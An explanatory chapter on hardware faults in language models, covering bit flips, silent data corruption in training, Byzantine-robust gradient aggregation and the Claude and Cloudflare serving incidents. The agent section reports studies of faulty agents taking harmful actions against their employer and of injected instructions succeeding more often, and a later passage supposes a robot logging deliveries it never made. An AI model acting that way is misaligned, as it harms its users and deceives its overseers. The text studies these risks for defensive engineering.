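A corrupted activation does less damage than a corrupted weight. If y_ij alone is wrong, the next layer spreads the error along row i, and the other rows stay correct until an attention step combines the rows. The fault also occurs only once, whereas a corrupted weight affects every later token until someone reloads the model. This is why Sun and colleagues found memory faults more harmful than computation faults.

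Normalisation layers limit the damage by rescaling each row to a standard size, commonly by dividing every number in the row by the row's root mean square. In a row of d numbers, none can then be larger than √d. Phi's rows have 3,072 numbers, so if a flip raises one activation to a million, normalisation reduces it to no more than about 55, before any fixed scaling that the layer applies. The other numbers in that row shrink almost to zero, so normalisation limits the size of the error but doesn't restore the lost information. Many of the smaller errors that remain don't affect the output, because the model outputs the token with the highest score, and a slight change in the scores doesn't change which token that is unless the top two were nearly tied.

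Huang and colleagues injected single bit flips into three models (Phi, DeepSeek and Gemma) on 13 tasks to measure how much the location and timing of a fault matter. The largest performance losses, averaged over the models, were 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on tasks with written answers.

Errors from early and middle blocks did slightly less harm than errors from the last three or four, because later blocks partly correct them. Phi scored 85.2% on a set of science questions without faults, 81.3–82.2% with faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.2–80.4% with faults in the last three. Within a block, faults did the most harm in the layer that compresses a wide row into a narrower one, because it concentrates the errors, and the least in the layer that widens the row.

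The first token of an answer is especially sensitive to computation faults. In a multiple-choice task, that token is usually the answer, so an error in an activation directly affects the choice. Computation faults at this stage lowered the three models' average accuracy on the science questions from 76.3% to 73.4%. Weight faults at the same stage lowered it only to 75.8%, and faults at later tokens had almost no effect.

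In longer answers, an error can also spread through the text, because a wrong token becomes part of the input for the rest. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step of a maths solution, which made the final answer wrong. Huang and colleagues took a single maths problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. At most positions the model still got the answer right nearly every time, but at two of them its accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suspect that the critical tokens are those the reasoning depends on, such as numbers used in a calculation, rather than words like "the".

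Longer answers also give the model a chance to recover. Sun and colleagues found that computation faults during the written reasoning barely affected the final answer. Both Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B withstood faults better when they wrote out their reasoning than when they were told to give only a number.

### Crashes and permanent defects

A bit flip can crash the program that runs a neural network, even though the network's arithmetic has no equivalent of a crash. The program calculates where each number is in memory, and a flipped bit can corrupt an address as easily as a weight. Experiments that change only weights and activations don't cover corrupted addresses.

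Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, instead flipped bits in the GPU's registers, which hold the numbers an instruction is about to use. They tested small versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. Most single flips had no effect. Crashes were more common than silent errors, and most crashes happened because the program tried to use an illegal memory address. Flips in the lower bits caused crashes about 17% of the time and silent errors less than 1% of the time. The highest exponent bit was again the exception, with silent errors in up to 24% of runs. Chai and colleagues counted an error as silent if even one token differed from the clean run, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Sun and colleagues.

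Some hardware faults are permanent defects rather than passing disturbances. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated such defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU. About half of the corrupted values became zero. When bits flipped, usually more than one flipped in the same value, and high-order bits flipped less often than low-order ones. An experiment that picks bits uniformly at random may therefore overestimate how often these defects flip the top exponent bit, and so how often they distort the output.

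These defects are also hard to notice. One common check looks for infinities and NaN ("not a number") values, but only about 1% of corrupted values in the simulations were of these kinds. The same defects can occur during training, when the errors can become part of the weights.

### Single bits that can wreck a model

Large models tolerate many random bit flips on average. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped about three of every 10,000 bits in the 8-bit weights of Qwen2.5-7B, or nearly 16 million bits per trial. They measured the damage by perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts text, and counted anything above 100 as a catastrophic failure. At a perplexity of 100, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Only 3.4% of 1,000 trials exceeded that threshold.

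A few of the flips cause most of the harm. In OPT-125M, a much smaller model, 26 of 500 trials ended in catastrophic failure, and the worst reached a perplexity of 6,442. Liu and Chen took representative cases, narrowed down the set of flipped bits, and tested the remaining bits one at a time. They found individual bits that could wreck the model on their own.

The traced bits all belonged to weights that multiply the same column of activations, column 706 of one layer. Activations in this column reached about 6, while those in neighbouring columns stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2. Changing a weight by δ changes the output by δ times the activation it multiplies, so the same flip changes the output about 30 times as much when the activation is 6 as when it is 0.2.

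The average effect of a bit flip is of limited use to an engineer. A model with a mean loss of 2% can still have a few bits that destroy it when flipped, and a test that samples bits at random will usually miss them.

### Agents

A language model that works as an agent calls software tools in a loop, and each result becomes part of its next input. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) compares clean runs of such agents with more than 4,300 runs in which two bits of a random weight were flipped. The tasks included controlling smart-home devices and handling messages and payments.

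The loop let the agents recover from some errors. In one set of tasks, faults sometimes made the model write a tool call in the wrong format. The agent still completed the task in 3–26% of these runs, depending on the model. In some cases, it found that the intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call.

In what Rubey and colleagues call a token storm, the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. The agents never recovered from these storms, which also wasted computing time. With faults, Qwen3.6-27B, the study's main model, produced 38% more output on average, and runs with storms accounted for 96% of the increase.

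Other faulty runs looked normal and would have passed a format check. The model wrote fluent text and valid tool calls, but the calls did the wrong thing, for example because the model misread a number or changed a payment without good reason.

### The five questions applied to bit flips

Most bit flips have no noticeable effect. A flip that produces an illegal address usually stops the program with an error message, and a spare can take over. With the remaining flips, the model keeps running. Some of these produce nonsense, and many produce plausible mistakes.

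A plausible mistake can't be recognized from the output alone, so engineers have to add a check. Huang and colleagues tested one that computes the first token twice and starts again if the two results differ. It caught 82% of the harmful computation faults they injected and lengthened the wait for the first token by only 3.4%. It works because a temporary fault is unlikely to affect both computations in the same way. A corrupted weight, however, would affect both, and they could produce the same wrong token. To detect that, an operator has to compare the weights with a clean copy or a stored signature.

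None of these experiments tested for Byzantine faults in the strict sense, where different observers see different symptoms, but such faults could still occur. If two users ask a server the same question and a computation fault occurs while it is answering one of them, only that user may get a wrong answer. A corrupted weight has more consistent effects, and with sampling off, the same prompt gives the same wrong answer each time. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* that one flip can make a model tend to repeat one string whatever the input, so even different prompts can give the same output.

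A random bit flip could in principle change the goal a model pursues, but these studies do not test for that. They mostly count wrong answers, which could increase either because the model has become worse at its task or because it is pursuing a different goal.

Rubey and colleagues come closest, because they also measured harmful behaviour. In scenarios that tempt an agent to harm its employer or colleagues, faults raised Qwen3.6-27B's rate of harmful actions from 33% to 42%, but the rate fell slightly in the two other models. The researchers want more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

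They also examined prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data an agent reads. On average, faults hardly changed how often these attacks succeeded. But one fault, which they had picked because it led to a successful attack, raised the success rate from 31% to 43% across all tasks, while the agent did its ordinary work as well as before. A random flip can therefore weaken a safeguard without making the model less capable. This is not evidence that the flip gave the model a new goal, since the harmful instructions came from the attacker.

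An attacker can also choose which bits to flip. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that well-chosen flips can make a model's answers false but still fluent.

Running several copies of a model and comparing their outputs is a good defence against random flips, which normally affect only one copy. Sampling has to be off, because otherwise healthy copies may also disagree. The protection fails if someone copies the corrupted weights to the other machines, because all the copies then share the same fault (a common-mode fault).

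## A faulty processor in a training run

A wrong calculation during training can become part of the weights, and every later copy of the model will then contain the error. In a finished model, a wrong calculation may spoil one answer, and a corrupted weight does harm only until somebody reloads the model.

Large models train on thousands of processors at once. In a common arrangement called data parallelism, each worker (a processor or a group of them) starts with the same weights and gets a different share of the training examples. One training step works as follows:

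1. In the forward pass, each worker runs the model on its examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are.
2. In the backward pass, it works back from the loss through the layers to find the gradient. This is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes.
3. The workers average their gradients.
4. Every worker subtracts a small multiple of the average from its weights.

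If w stands for the weights, g₁ to gₙ for the gradients of n workers and γ for the step size, then

new w = w − γ × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

An error of size e in one gradient therefore changes every worker's weights by γe/n. The workers' copies of the model stay identical, so comparing them does not expose the error. Averaging also hides which machine was at fault, as Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*.

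### Faulty machines paired with healthy ones

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Some had passed at first and failed only after use in training. The researchers paired each machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. Their software fixed the order of every operation so that two healthy machines would give identical results, which meant any difference came from the fault.

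They made three comparisons:

- **Single calculations.** After each part of a layer, they overwrote the faulty machine's result with the healthy one's, so that errors could not build up. Three machines made no errors in this test. On the worst, about 2.9% of the numbers from the forward attention step were wrong, some of them by factors of more than a hundred.
- **Single steps.** They reset the weights after every step and compared the gradients. The difference never exceeded 5.1% of the length of the true gradient.
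- **Whole runs.** They let both machines train without correction. The loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights drifted steadily apart.

Checking for errors also changed how often they occurred. One machine rarely produced errors when the researchers checked every part of every layer, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they checked only once per step. The researchers think this happened because frequent checks leave the processors less busy, and these faults appear mainly under load.

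The drift in the weights is less alarming than it sounds. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, then drifted about as fast as machines with far more errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault merely pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the problem determines how fast the paths separate. They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions. On most of the faulty machines, the fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine, and the two models' answers differed no more than they would after a different shuffle of the training examples.

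In the one disastrous case, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model got every question in that test wrong, whereas the healthy machine's model got 91% right. On other machines, a similar jump came earlier and the model had time to recover. Each model trained on a single machine, so no healthy workers diluted the errors.

### Which flips do damage

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) created the faults themselves. They trained a small language model with 60 million weights on one GPU, and in about one step in ten they flipped a chosen bit in the bfloat16 inputs to some of its matrix multiplications.

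Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. If one counts the exponent bits from 0 for the lowest to 7 for the highest, flipping bit j multiplies or divides a number by 2 to the power 2ʲ. The results follow the size of that factor:

| Exponent bit | Factor | Effect after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 2, 4, 16 | None measurable |
| 3, 4 | 256, 65,536 | Higher loss |
| 5, 6, 7 | 4.3 billion or more | NaN |

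A NaN is the result of an operation with no defined answer, such as subtracting infinity from infinity. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so it can spread from one gradient to every copy of the model. This ruins the run, but a simple check detects the NaN. Flips of bits 3 and 4 are harder to notice because training continues and the model learns less well.

Bit flips in the forward pass did little lasting harm. In the backward pass, some flips raised the length of the gradient from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and a few made it infinite. Engineers normally limit such jumps by clipping, which multiplies any gradient longer than a limit τ by τ/length. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient froze training.

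Clipping fails if the gradient's length is infinite, because the factor τ/length is then zero, which sets the whole gradient to zero. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that in a large cluster, one faulty worker could erase the work thousands of healthy workers did in that step. They did not test this because they had only one GPU.

The damage also depended on how often the fault occurred. For one sensitive calculation, the loss was 4.30 without faults. It rose to 7.38 with a fault at every step, 4.77 with a fault at one step in ten and 4.33 with a fault at one in a hundred. A fault at one step in a thousand made no difference. Real faults occur at lower rates than most of these.

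### Damage that the loss curve hides

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) used more realistic errors, taken from simulations of defects in NVIDIA's H100 GPU. They trained two small GPT-2 models from scratch 7,664 times on 16 GPUs, one of which produced these errors. Depending on the model and number format, 57–76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

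| Number format | Within 1% of normal | More than 1% off | No valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The 8-bit format failed most often, but its failures were almost always easy to notice. It covers a narrow range of values, so a fault tends either to do nothing or to produce a NaN. An engineer who can restart a run may prefer the 8-bit format to float16, where more of the damaged runs finish and look usable.

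Faults in the gradients of the weights had little effect, partly because averaging with the gradients from 15 healthy GPUs diluted them. Faults in a layer's outputs did more harm because they corrupted further calculations on the faulty GPU before the averaging. In some runs the loss looked normal throughout while the weights drifted, and the finished models did somewhat worse on two language tests.

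The loss curve can also draw attention to the wrong faults. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both the largest rise in loss during training and the rise that remained at the end. In a transformer's attention step, each token has a "query" and a "key", and how well one token's query matches another's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at the time, yet they left the largest rise at the end. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger jumps that faded. The test was severe, corrupting 100,000 numbers in each affected step.

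### What developers have reported

Google expected silent data corruption to affect training "every week or two", according to *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models. Meta (2025), in a post on how it keeps its AI hardware reliable, reported about one silent fault per thousand devices. Engineers had reduced the rate of bit flips from causes such as radiation to one per million.

The most detailed figures come from ByteDance, where Lei, Zheng and colleagues ran a detector called AEGIS during 35 million GPU-hours of training (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026). It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, which is close to Google's estimate.

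These faults are hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues trained the same small model 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. In another case, a GPU failed a memory test and then passed every test after a restart, but the fault returned a month later. The manufacturer's diagnostic software detected faults in only two of eight machines the team knew were faulty. All eight had passed such tests before they entered service, so their faults were probably harder to detect than average.

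Developers therefore check calculations during training by repeating them. This works because arithmetic has a right answer, even if nobody knows what the finished model should output. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's software immediately repeated any step that looked suspicious and compared the results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps and found real hardware faults in 6% of those, or about one step in 6,700 overall. It identified faulty chips within minutes, which had sometimes taken many hours in earlier runs.

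Training software often computes the same intermediate results twice to save memory. AEGIS compares the two versions and checks other suspicious calculations when a GPU would otherwise be idle. In production it slowed training by 0.86%.

When a processor is faulty, the training run usually continues with no sign of a problem. The processor's errors are not directed at any goal. The fault is Byzantine only in the broad sense, because all the workers receive the same wrong average. Averaging spreads the error from one machine to every copy of the weights, so replicas that share an average do not protect one another.

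### Why no weighted average is safe

Recomputation helps less if the worker is untrustworthy. In federated learning, for example, hospitals or phone owners train a shared model without handing over their data, and an attacker may control some of the participants. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) looked for a rule for combining gradients when f of the n workers may send anything. Those f workers have access to the rule and all the honest gradients, and they can collude. A reliable central server collects the gradients and updates the weights.

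The generals' algorithm would only ensure that all the computers use the same gradient, even if that gradient is wrong. If every worker repeated every calculation, there would be no point in dividing up the work.

Giving some workers more weight than others does not help either. Suppose the server computes

F = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

where none of the weights λ is zero. Let U be any result that the attacker would like. If worker n is faulty, it can send

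gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁)/λₙ

The honest terms cancel, and F equals U. Suppose seven workers have equal weights and the six honest gradients add up to 66. To make the average −100, the faulty worker sends −766, because (66 − 766)/7 = −100. The server could prevent this by setting λₙ to zero, but it would have to know which worker was faulty.

### Krum

Instead of averaging the gradients, the server could do better by choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This withstands one faulty worker but not two. One of them can send an extreme value that moves the average far from the correct gradients, and the other can send that average, which always has the smallest sum of squared distances.

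Blanchard and colleagues' solution is to ignore the most distant gradients. They called their rule Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. For each worker i, the server computes the score

s(i) = sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 gradients gⱼ nearest to gᵢ

and uses the gradient with the lowest score. The bars stand for distance. For real gradients, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences over all the weights.

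The example below has seven workers, two of them faulty, so each score counts 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours. Each gradient is a single number. Workers A to E are honest, and their gradients average 11.2. F and G collude. G sends 244, and F sends 50, which is the average of all seven gradients.

| Worker | Gradient | Squared distances to all others | Three nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 57,538 | 10, 11, 12 | 4 + 9 + 16 = 29 |
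| B | 10 | 56,390 | 11, 8, 12 | 1 + 4 + 4 = **9** |
| C | 11 | 55,837 | 10, 12, 8 | 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 |
| D | 12 | 55,298 | 11, 10, 15 | 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 |
| E | 15 | 53,765 | 12, 11, 10 | 9 + 16 + 25 = 50 |
| F (faulty) | 50 | **45,190** | 15, 12, 11 | 1,225 + 1,444 + 1,521 = 4,190 |
| G (faulty) | 244 | 308,642 | 50, 15, 12 | 37,636 + 52,441 + 53,824 = 143,901 |

The simpler rule selects F's 50, which is also the plain average. Krum selects B's 10.

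The rule works because it scores each worker against three neighbours. A faulty worker has at most one faulty partner, so at least two of its neighbours are honest, and its score is low only if it sends something close to honest gradients. In general, Krum needs at least 2f + 3 workers to tolerate f faulty ones, two more than a vote needs when all the healthy units give identical answers.

The proof also requires that the honest gradients not vary too much. For seven workers with two faulty, the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one must be less than about 14% of the true gradient's length. The honest numbers in the example are more spread out than that, so the theorem does not cover them, although Krum chose well. Workers can reduce the variation by using more training examples per step.

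### Attacks inside normal variation

Krum avoids selecting an extreme gradient from a faulty worker, but honest gradients differ from one another, and an attacker can bias the result while staying within their range. Suppose F and G both send 8, the same as A. Each 8 has two neighbours at distance 0 and one at distance 2, for a score of 4. B still scores 9, so Krum selects 8, the lowest honest value. None of the seven numbers looks suspicious, and the attacker can do the same at every step.

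Other robust rules do only slightly better here. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes two that treat each weight separately. One takes the median, and the other takes a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The median is 10, and the trimmed mean, with two values dropped at each end, is 9.7. The plain average, 10.3, would have been closest to the honest value of 11.2, so protection against extreme values can make a subtle attack more effective.

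*A Little Is Enough* (2019) presents an attack of this kind that shifts each number in the gradient slightly away from the average. The attack worked against the trimmed mean, Krum, and Bulyan, a rule that combines the other two.

Bulyan was a response to an earlier attack, which *Cronus* (2019) describes. Suppose a model has a million weights and the honest gradients vary by about 1 in each. Two honest gradients are then about 2 million apart in squared distance, because both vary, but the average of all the honest gradients is only about 1 million from each of them. A faulty worker can therefore send that average with one number changed by up to 1,000, which adds 1,000², or 1 million, and still be about as close to the honest gradients as they are to each other. Bulyan first selects gradients with a rule such as Krum, then applies a kind of trimmed mean to each weight, which removes the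 extreme number. But it tolerates only about a quarter of the workers being faulty.

Later defences are designed to reduce the random variation that can hide an attack. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) combines the workers' momentums, which are running averages of their gradients over many steps, so some of the variation cancels out. It also adapts MultiKrum, a version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring gradients, to tolerate any minority of faulty workers. Practitioners often preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it performed better, but the standard version had no theoretical guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues proved it robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

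Most of these rules guarantee that training will settle somewhere, but faulty workers may heavily influence where, as *AGGREGATHOR* points out. According to *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023), earlier methods are also unsuitable for large models because their errors grow with the number of weights.

### Honest workers with different data

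Krum's proof assumes that all honest workers draw their examples at random from the same data. A company that trains a model in its own data centre can ensure this by shuffling the examples, but hospitals that train a model together without sharing their records cannot.

Suppose instead that worker F in the table is honest. It is the only children's hospital in the group, and 50 is the correct gradient for its patients. Its score is still 4,190, and Krum still selects 10, although the average over the six honest workers would be 17.7. If Krum passes over F's gradient in this way at every step, the model learns almost nothing from the children's hospital, even though those patients may be the ones it most needs to improve on.

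The server cannot correct this by looking at the gradients, because an unusual hospital and a faulty one can send the same numbers. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the published version of Blanchard and colleagues' work, lists biases in workers' local data as a cause of Byzantine failures, along with software bugs and attacks. MultiKrum uses more of the honest gradients, but it still selects gradients that resemble the others.

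### An objective that every worker shares

The guarantee also depends on the objective, the measure that training is meant to improve. Blanchard and colleagues define a correct worker as one whose gradient is, on average, the true gradient of that objective. Their proof does not cover whether the objective is what the developers want.

Suppose developers train the hospital robot with a score that counts logged deliveries, and the robot can log a delivery without making it. All seven workers compute accurate gradients of this score, and all seven gradients make false entries more likely. The gradients lie close together, so Krum selects one of them. If one worker used a corrected score that counted only real deliveries, its gradient could be the outlier, and Krum would then reject it.

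## Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had become worse. These complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. It found three faults, all in the software that runs the trained models rather than in their weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, explains them.

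### Three faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic wants Claude's answers to be equally good on every chip.

| Fault | Models | Began | Main fix | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation |
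| Corrupted probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time |

The misrouted requests went to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. The postmortem does not explain why these servers gave worse answers to short prompts. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the servers, sent many more short prompts to the million-token servers. The share of requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service it never exceeded 0.18%.

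About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A low rate per message can affect this many people because each of them sends many messages. If every message has the same independent probability p of going astray, the chance that at least one of m messages does so is

1 − (1 − p)^m

This reaches 30% after about 45 messages if p is 0.8%, and after about two if p is 16%. But a server that had answered one message usually got the follow-ups too, so the messages were not independent. Some users therefore had a long run of bad answers while others had none.

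A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the second fault. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely fits the context, so a Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English answer. A program can look for out-of-place characters, and Anthropic has added a test for them to its release process.

### How the most probable token disappeared

The third fault affected the step that picks each token. Claude's software uses top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and draws one of those. This excludes the many unlikely tokens that would turn the text into nonsense.

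Ranking the tokens is complicated because the models are too large for one chip. Anthropic splits each model over tens of chips or more. Each chip computes only some of the probabilities, so the chips have to exchange data to rank the tokens. The software used approximate top-k, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens but may make mistakes near the bottom of the list, where they hardly matter.

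The trouble started with a mismatch in precision. The models compute probabilities in bfloat16, the 16-bit format described earlier, but the part of the TPU that does this arithmetic is built for 32-bit numbers. XLA, the compiler that translates the program into instructions for the chip, converts some operations to 32 bits to make them run faster. The setting that allows this is on by default.

Suppose the two most likely tokens are "left", with a probability of 0.4010, and "right", with 0.4005 (these numbers are invented). An operation in 32 bits ranks "left" first. In bfloat16 both probabilities round to 0.4004, and an operation can break the tie by ranking "right" first. If a later step combines the two results and assumes they refer to the same token, "left" can be dropped altogether.

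The fault then developed as follows:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token when random sampling was off. They added a workaround.
2. In August 2025, they traced the problem to the mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit operations.
3. On 26 August, they released new sampling code that dealt with the mismatch. They removed the workaround, since it no longer seemed necessary.
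4. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in approximate top-k. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results. Now these reached users.

The harm from dropping a token depends on what replaces it. Suppose a model is about to write a dose in milligrams and gives "5" a probability of 90%, "10" 6%, "50" 3% and everything else 1%. If the software drops "5" and rescales the rest to add up to one, the model writes "10" 60% of the time and "50" 30% of the time, and the sentence still reads well. If the two most likely tokens were "big" and "large", dropping "big" would do no harm.

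The bug was also hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact top-k, which turned out to slow the system much less than it once had, and moved some more operations to 32 bits.

### Why it took weeks to find the faults

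None of the three faults stopped the service. Before a release, Anthropic's engineers normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, made spot checks, and tried the change on a small group of users. The evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, like the damaged models in the bit-flip experiments.

Anthropic also blames its reliance on noisy evaluations. If a model gets 80% of 500 test questions right, chance alone typically moves the score by roughly √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. A fault that makes 0.8% of answers wrong would lower the score by only 0.64 points. Detecting such a drop clearly would take about 40,000 questions, which would reduce the noise to 0.2 points. In the worst hour the drop could have been as large as 13 points, but only an evaluation that went through the same load balancer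 as the users' requests would have shown it.

User reports did not point to any one cause, because each fault had its own symptoms and its frequency varied between platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. Even on 9 September, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed only two faults.

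User complaints are weak evidence that a system has deteriorated. A month later, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) described a similar investigation at OpenAI, whose users thought the coding agent Codex had got worse. The team found some smaller problems and shifts in behaviour, but no large fault that would explain a steady decline.

Two different answers to the same prompt do not prove that a server is faulty. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, ran an agent on 80 tasks with and without prefix caching, a common technique that reuses calculations for text that several prompts begin with. Everything else stayed the same, including the random seed. Caching changed what the agent did in 36.2% of the tasks with 16-bit weights and in 75.0% with 4-bit weights. In a simpler test, it changed the results of individual tasks without shifting the average accuracy.

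Some outsiders thought better tests of the code itself would have helped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of a program against known right answers. The criticism is partly fair for the third fault, because the right output of top-k is known to be the k largest numbers. But a test of top-k alone could have passed, because the bug depended on what ran around it. A check on the live system that the shortlist always included the most probable token would have been more likely to catch the bug.

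### Gray failure

Cloud engineers use the term "gray failure" for faults that users notice but monitors miss. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a case in which at least one user or program finds a system unhealthy while the system's own monitor reports it healthy. The paper draws on incidents at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and attributes most of them to such faults.

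| | Users see no problem | At least one user sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor sees no problem | Healthy, or a fault too small to matter yet | Gray failure |
| Monitor sees a problem | Early warning, or a false alarm | Crash or other detected failure |

In one of the Azure cases, virtual machines lost their network connections, for example because of a faulty driver. The monitor kept receiving their "I am alive" messages because these travelled through the host computer instead of the broken connection. Nothing triggered a repair until a user complained.

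Spare parts can make gray failures worse. Suppose a request has to reach m servers through a network with n central switches, and the traffic to each server goes through one switch chosen at random. The chance that the request uses a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m, which is the earlier formula with p = 1/n. With 4 switches and 20 servers, it is 99.7%. The network sends traffic around a switch that crashes, but it keeps using one that silently loses some of the data, so nearly every request may suffer. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one of them is silently losing data.

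Claude's faults fit the definition closely, because Anthropic's measurements looked normal while users saw Thai characters and broken code. The compiler bug also illustrates the risk of masking, which Huang and colleagues warn about. Protocols that tolerate Byzantine faults can in principle hide a gray failure, but operators may then leave the faulty part in place, and such parts can accumulate until there are too many to tolerate. Anthropic's workaround was a few lines of code rather than a Byzantine protocol, but it hid an unknown bug for eight months.

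Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something close to what users experience and combining observations from many places. Anthropic's plans are similar and include more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the servers that customers use, and better tools for tracing complaints. Its task is harder than Azure's, because judging whether an answer is good is harder than measuring a network delay.

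### Two cases from 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces similar complaints that spring to three changes in its products, none of them in the models or the servers that run them. One change was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once after a long pause, but a bug deleted it at every turn from then on. Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests and the company's own use of the product all missed the bug.

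In another of the changes, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, then reversed this a month later because users preferred better answers. The software did what its engineers intended, so whether this was a failure depends on whose idea of correct service one adopts.

An incident at Cloudflare, which runs other companies' models for its customers, had more serious consequences. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Cornelißen (2026) describes the sequence in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*. One group of GPUs read the prompt and stored intermediate results in memory, and a second group used them to write the answer. The model's settings allowed prompts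 of 1,048,576 tokens, but the first group had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew this and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error message.

SGLang did reject them internally, but it replaced them with a one-token placeholder and let the request continue. The first group then filled one page of memory, and the second read all the pages reserved for the full prompt, including those that still held remnants of other customers' requests. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 answers included other people's text in fluent prose. Cloudflare's tests had checked status codes and speed, but not content. *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu* (Baba Aissa, 2026) dates the first alert to 8 September, when an outside security researcher reported the problem.

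Engineers often try to make a system stop cleanly rather than return a wrong value. With this bug, SGLang detected the problem, but the user still received a plausible answer. A checksum, a short number computed from the data before and after transfer, can catch this kind of mismatch. SGLang offers one, but it is off by default because it takes extra work.

### The five questions applied to Claude's faults

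Claude kept answering, and no automatic signal alerted Anthropic to the problem. Anthropic learned of it from user reports, which were mixed with complaints that had other causes. Users could see the misplaced Thai characters, but a user who got a slightly worse answer had nothing to compare it with.

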